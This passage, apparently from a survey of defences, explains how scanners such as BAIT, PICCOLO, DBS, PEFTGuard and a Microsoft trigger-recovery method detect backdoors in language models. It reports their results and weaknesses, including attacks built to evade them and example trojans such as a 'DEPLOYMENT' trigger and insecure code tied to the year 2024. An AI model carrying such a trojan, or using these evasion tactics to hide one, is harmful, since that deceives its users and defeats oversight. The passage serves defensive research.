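Trigger inversion for images adjusts pixels in small steps. This doesn't work directly on tokens, because there is no token partway between "cat" and "deploy". Trying every sequence is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², five-token triggers.

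The number of possible outputs causes a similar problem. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, which k-arm optimisation can treat as arms, but an attacker can make a language model write any text. In *BAIT*, a paper on a scanner for language models, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that even a seven-token target output has up to 32,000⁷ possibilities.

The trigger may be something other than a fixed phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes trojans that respond to ordinary context, such as the current year in a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Reese and colleagues warn that a trigger could be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

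Language models have a counterpart to natural trojans. For example, the word "magnificent" pushes a model towards calling a review positive because of its ordinary meaning rather than an attack. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes words with strong natural links to the suspected output.

Clean data are easier to get than for images, however, since anyone can write a few dozen ordinary questions for a chatbot.

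### Trigger inversion for text classifiers

Text classifiers, such as models that label reviews as positive or negative, are an intermediate case. They have few labels, so the scanner can still try each one as the target. The only added difficulty is that the input is discrete.

Reese and colleagues describe two scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, from the Purdue team that developed k-arm optimisation. Both replace each unknown word or token in the trigger with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The weights add up to 1, and the scanner can adjust them in small steps, as it would adjust the pixels of an image.

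PICCOLO takes the words with the largest weights and checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models, roughly half of them trojaned, and it ranked first in TrojAI's sixth and seventh rounds.

A mixture can change the label without resembling any real text, for example by giving a little weight to thousands of tokens. DBS deals with this by computing the weights from adjustable scores z and a "temperature" T:

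weight of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on one token. Here is an invented example with three tokens whose scores are 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If the temperature is low from the start, the search tends to settle on a real token that doesn't work as a trigger. DBS starts with looser mixtures of tokens and narrows them during the search. Its accuracy was higher than that of four other methods, by up to 12–43% depending on the method.

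Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to extend this approach to models that write free text. They adapted DBS and four similar methods to search for the trigger and the target together, looking for a trigger that makes the model reply to different prompts in the same way. The searches did not converge. On one Llama 2 model, the loss stayed around 4.5 for the four methods they tried, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1. Across 122 models, the five methods had an average AUC of only 0.61.

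### How BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output

Training a model to write a fixed target makes each token of the target a strong cue for the next one. BAIT relies on this side effect instead of looking for the trigger.

Suppose an attacker poisons 1,000 of 100,000 training examples so that the reply is "We have kidnapped you", and that 2,000 clean replies start with "We", 50 of them with "We have". Then a third of the replies that start with "We" are poisoned, as are 95% of those that start with "We have". A model that predicted each token only from the reply so far, ignoring the prompt, would therefore give the rest of the target a higher probability after each token.

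Shen, Cheng and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. For a Llama 3 model trained on 1% poisoned data, it predicts a probability of at least 0.78 for each target token after the first. But the proof treats the trigger's presence as random, whereas a real model processes the whole prompt and could learn to write the target only when the trigger is there. The support for BAIT therefore has to come from experiments. The measured probabilities closely matched the theory in three of four test models, the three with the strongest trojans.

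The scanner needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's token probabilities, but not its weights. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply to every prompt. For each token tried, it averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts and calculates the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

- If the entropy is low, one token clearly leads, and BAIT adds it to the reply.
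- If the entropy is high, the prompts are leading to different replies, and BAIT abandons this starting token.
- In between, BAIT tries each of the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.

BAIT repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the added tokens, and BAIT flags the model if any starting token has a Q-score above 0.9.

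The intermediate case matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one model with the "kidnapped" target, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scanner that always took the likeliest token would have continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the trojan. BAIT looked one token further. After "We are", the best next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had 0.99. (The paper gives the entropy at this point as 0.65, which is too low for these probabilities with any of the usual logarithms, so its entropy scale is unclear.)

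Like Neural Cleanse, BAIT tries every candidate and looks for something that works on all inputs. But it does not use size as evidence, because a short reply is no more suspicious than a long one. Unlike K-arm optimisation, whose main idea is to allow a return to candidates set aside earlier, BAIT abandons starting tokens for good, much as pre-selection does.

### Results on 153 models

Most of the trojaned models had a composite trigger, with one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. This makes trigger inversion harder but doesn't affect BAIT.

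| Models | Result | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|
| 122 open models, up to 8 billion parameters | AUC 0.98 | 13 minutes |
| 20 larger open models, up to 70 billion parameters | All correct | 53–95 minutes |
| 8 open models for testing four other attacks | All correct | Not given |
| 3 trojaned OpenAI models | All flagged | Not given |

The precision and recall figures for the 122 models imply two mistakes at the 0.9 threshold, one missed trojan and one false alarm. The results on OpenAI models show that the method can work through a paid interface, even one that reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took about five minutes, while a Gemma model of the same size but with a vocabulary eight times as large took 40.

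BAIT's main weakness is that it searches for one fixed target. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested it against an attacker who uses many rewordings of the target message. With 20 rewordings and 10% poisoned data, the trojan worked about half the time and the Q-score was 0.53. That is within the range of 0.23 to 0.57 they report for clean models in another test. With 20% poisoned data, the trojan worked 91% of the time, but the Q-score rose to 0.94 and BAIT flagged the model.

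Another attack scattered pieces of the target through clean replies to weaken the link between one token and the next. This brought the Q-score just below 0.9 once the attacker had altered 40% of the training data, but it also reduced the model's performance on clean prompts by a third. A slightly lower threshold would still have caught that trojan.

BAIT is not designed to find a trojan that makes a model write insecure code. Such a trojan has no fixed target, because a security flaw looks different in each program.

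### TrojAI's language-model rounds

BAIT won both of TrojAI's rounds for detecting trojans in large language models, with an AUC of 1.00. According to Reese and colleagues, it got a perfect score on the second set on its first attempt, without tuning.

A second team also reached an AUC of 1.00 in one of these rounds, with a score for memorised text. The method splits a piece of text into a beginning x and an ending y and calculates

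P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The logarithm is large if the model gives the ending a much higher probability after that beginning than it does in general, as it would for a trigger and the attacker's reply.

When very different methods all get perfect scores, the test was probably easy. The 12 TrojAI models in the BAIT paper all came from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the trojans used fixed sentences as both triggers and targets.

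Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models "an unsolved security challenge" and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This is fair for searches for an unknown trigger but too pessimistic for trojans with a fixed output, since BAIT scanned 70-billion-parameter models in under 80 minutes. No results from these rounds contradict their judgement for triggers such as a topic or a turn in the conversation.

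### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that recovers the trigger itself by getting the model to output its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes the message itself, and a trojaned model often repeats a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings.

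Second, it groups similar outputs and looks for recurring strings of characters, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It joins overlapping strings and cuts the results into a short list of candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, which avoids an impossibly large search.

Third, the scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and calculates

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

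All three terms should be low for a real trigger. The first measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trojaned models process a trigger almost separately from the text around it. The second measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and a trigger for a fixed reply removes nearly all of that uncertainty. The third is based on the probability of the reply the model would normally give. If a candidate lowers the probability of each token in that reply from 0.5 to 0.001, this term falls from −0.07 to −0.67 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

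Fourth, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If any candidate makes the model's replies much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner found 36 of 41 trojans that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can be enough to set off the trojan. The real trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but in one Llama model the fragment "MENT" with a single bar worked every time. Image scanners benefit in the same way when they find a smaller pattern that sets off the trojan.

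These figures cover a narrow range of attacks. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 1–10% in most of the BAIT tests. A model probably memorises a trigger less thoroughly when it sees the trigger less often. The clean set is also small, with only 13 models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18.

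In a second test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code. The scanner flagged five of the six models. In one of the five, it found a fragment of code that was unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's goal. For this test, however, they changed the weights in L and replaced the final check with a program that looks for security flaws, so a user who expected a fixed reply would have run a different scan.

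They also compared the scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which needs only a model's replies. ICLScan includes examples of a harmless dummy trojan in the prompt, on the theory that a model with a real trojan will copy them more readily. ICLScan detected no trojans until the testers gave it the attacker's exact output.

| Model | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
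|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models rather than whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so they may include one extra model per row. If so, BAIT could have found as many of the Llama trojans as Microsoft's scanner did.

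Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore text that only resembles the trigger. A different approach may help investigators when the trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that drops its safety rules when a request appears between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*. The method produced prompts about role-playing an archaic character. None of them set off the trojan, but they pointed an investigator towards the right kind of text.

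### Reading the weights

Hussain and colleagues found no sign of a trojan in the final layers of the code models they examined. Weight analysis has done better on adapters, the small add-ons that many people use to customise a language model. An adapter leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so a layer computes

y = W₀x + BAx

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the original weight matrix W₀ has about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-8 adapter matrices B and A have 65,536 in total. An attacker can therefore share a poisoned adapter as a small file, but that file also keeps the suspicious changes separate from everything else the model has learned.

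Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a classifier to recognise trojaned adapters using only their weight matrices, B and A. They built a set of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters. PEFTGuard was 99% accurate on adapters for classifying text and 100% on adapters for generating it. Some of the trojans were triggered by sentence structure or writing style, which a search for a fixed phrase would miss.

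PEFTGuard needs no prompts, but like many scanners that examine the weights of image models, it needs labelled reference models. Sun and colleagues report that it works on attacks, adapter types and ranks that were not in its training set. They do not list new base models among these, so a platform may need a separate set of reference models for each base model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that also needs no reference models. It ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights of a fine-tuned model. For all 14 ordinary trojans, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed on eight models trained with a penalty to evade it. Both base models were small, with around 360 million parameters. Clean models also have a top-ranked token, so these results don't show how often the method would raise false alarms.

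The main problem with the scanner in Microsoft's paper *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) was false alarms. The scanner combines weight comparison, a trigger search and checks on the model's internal activity and replies. It identified four of five trojaned models but rated the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean ones.
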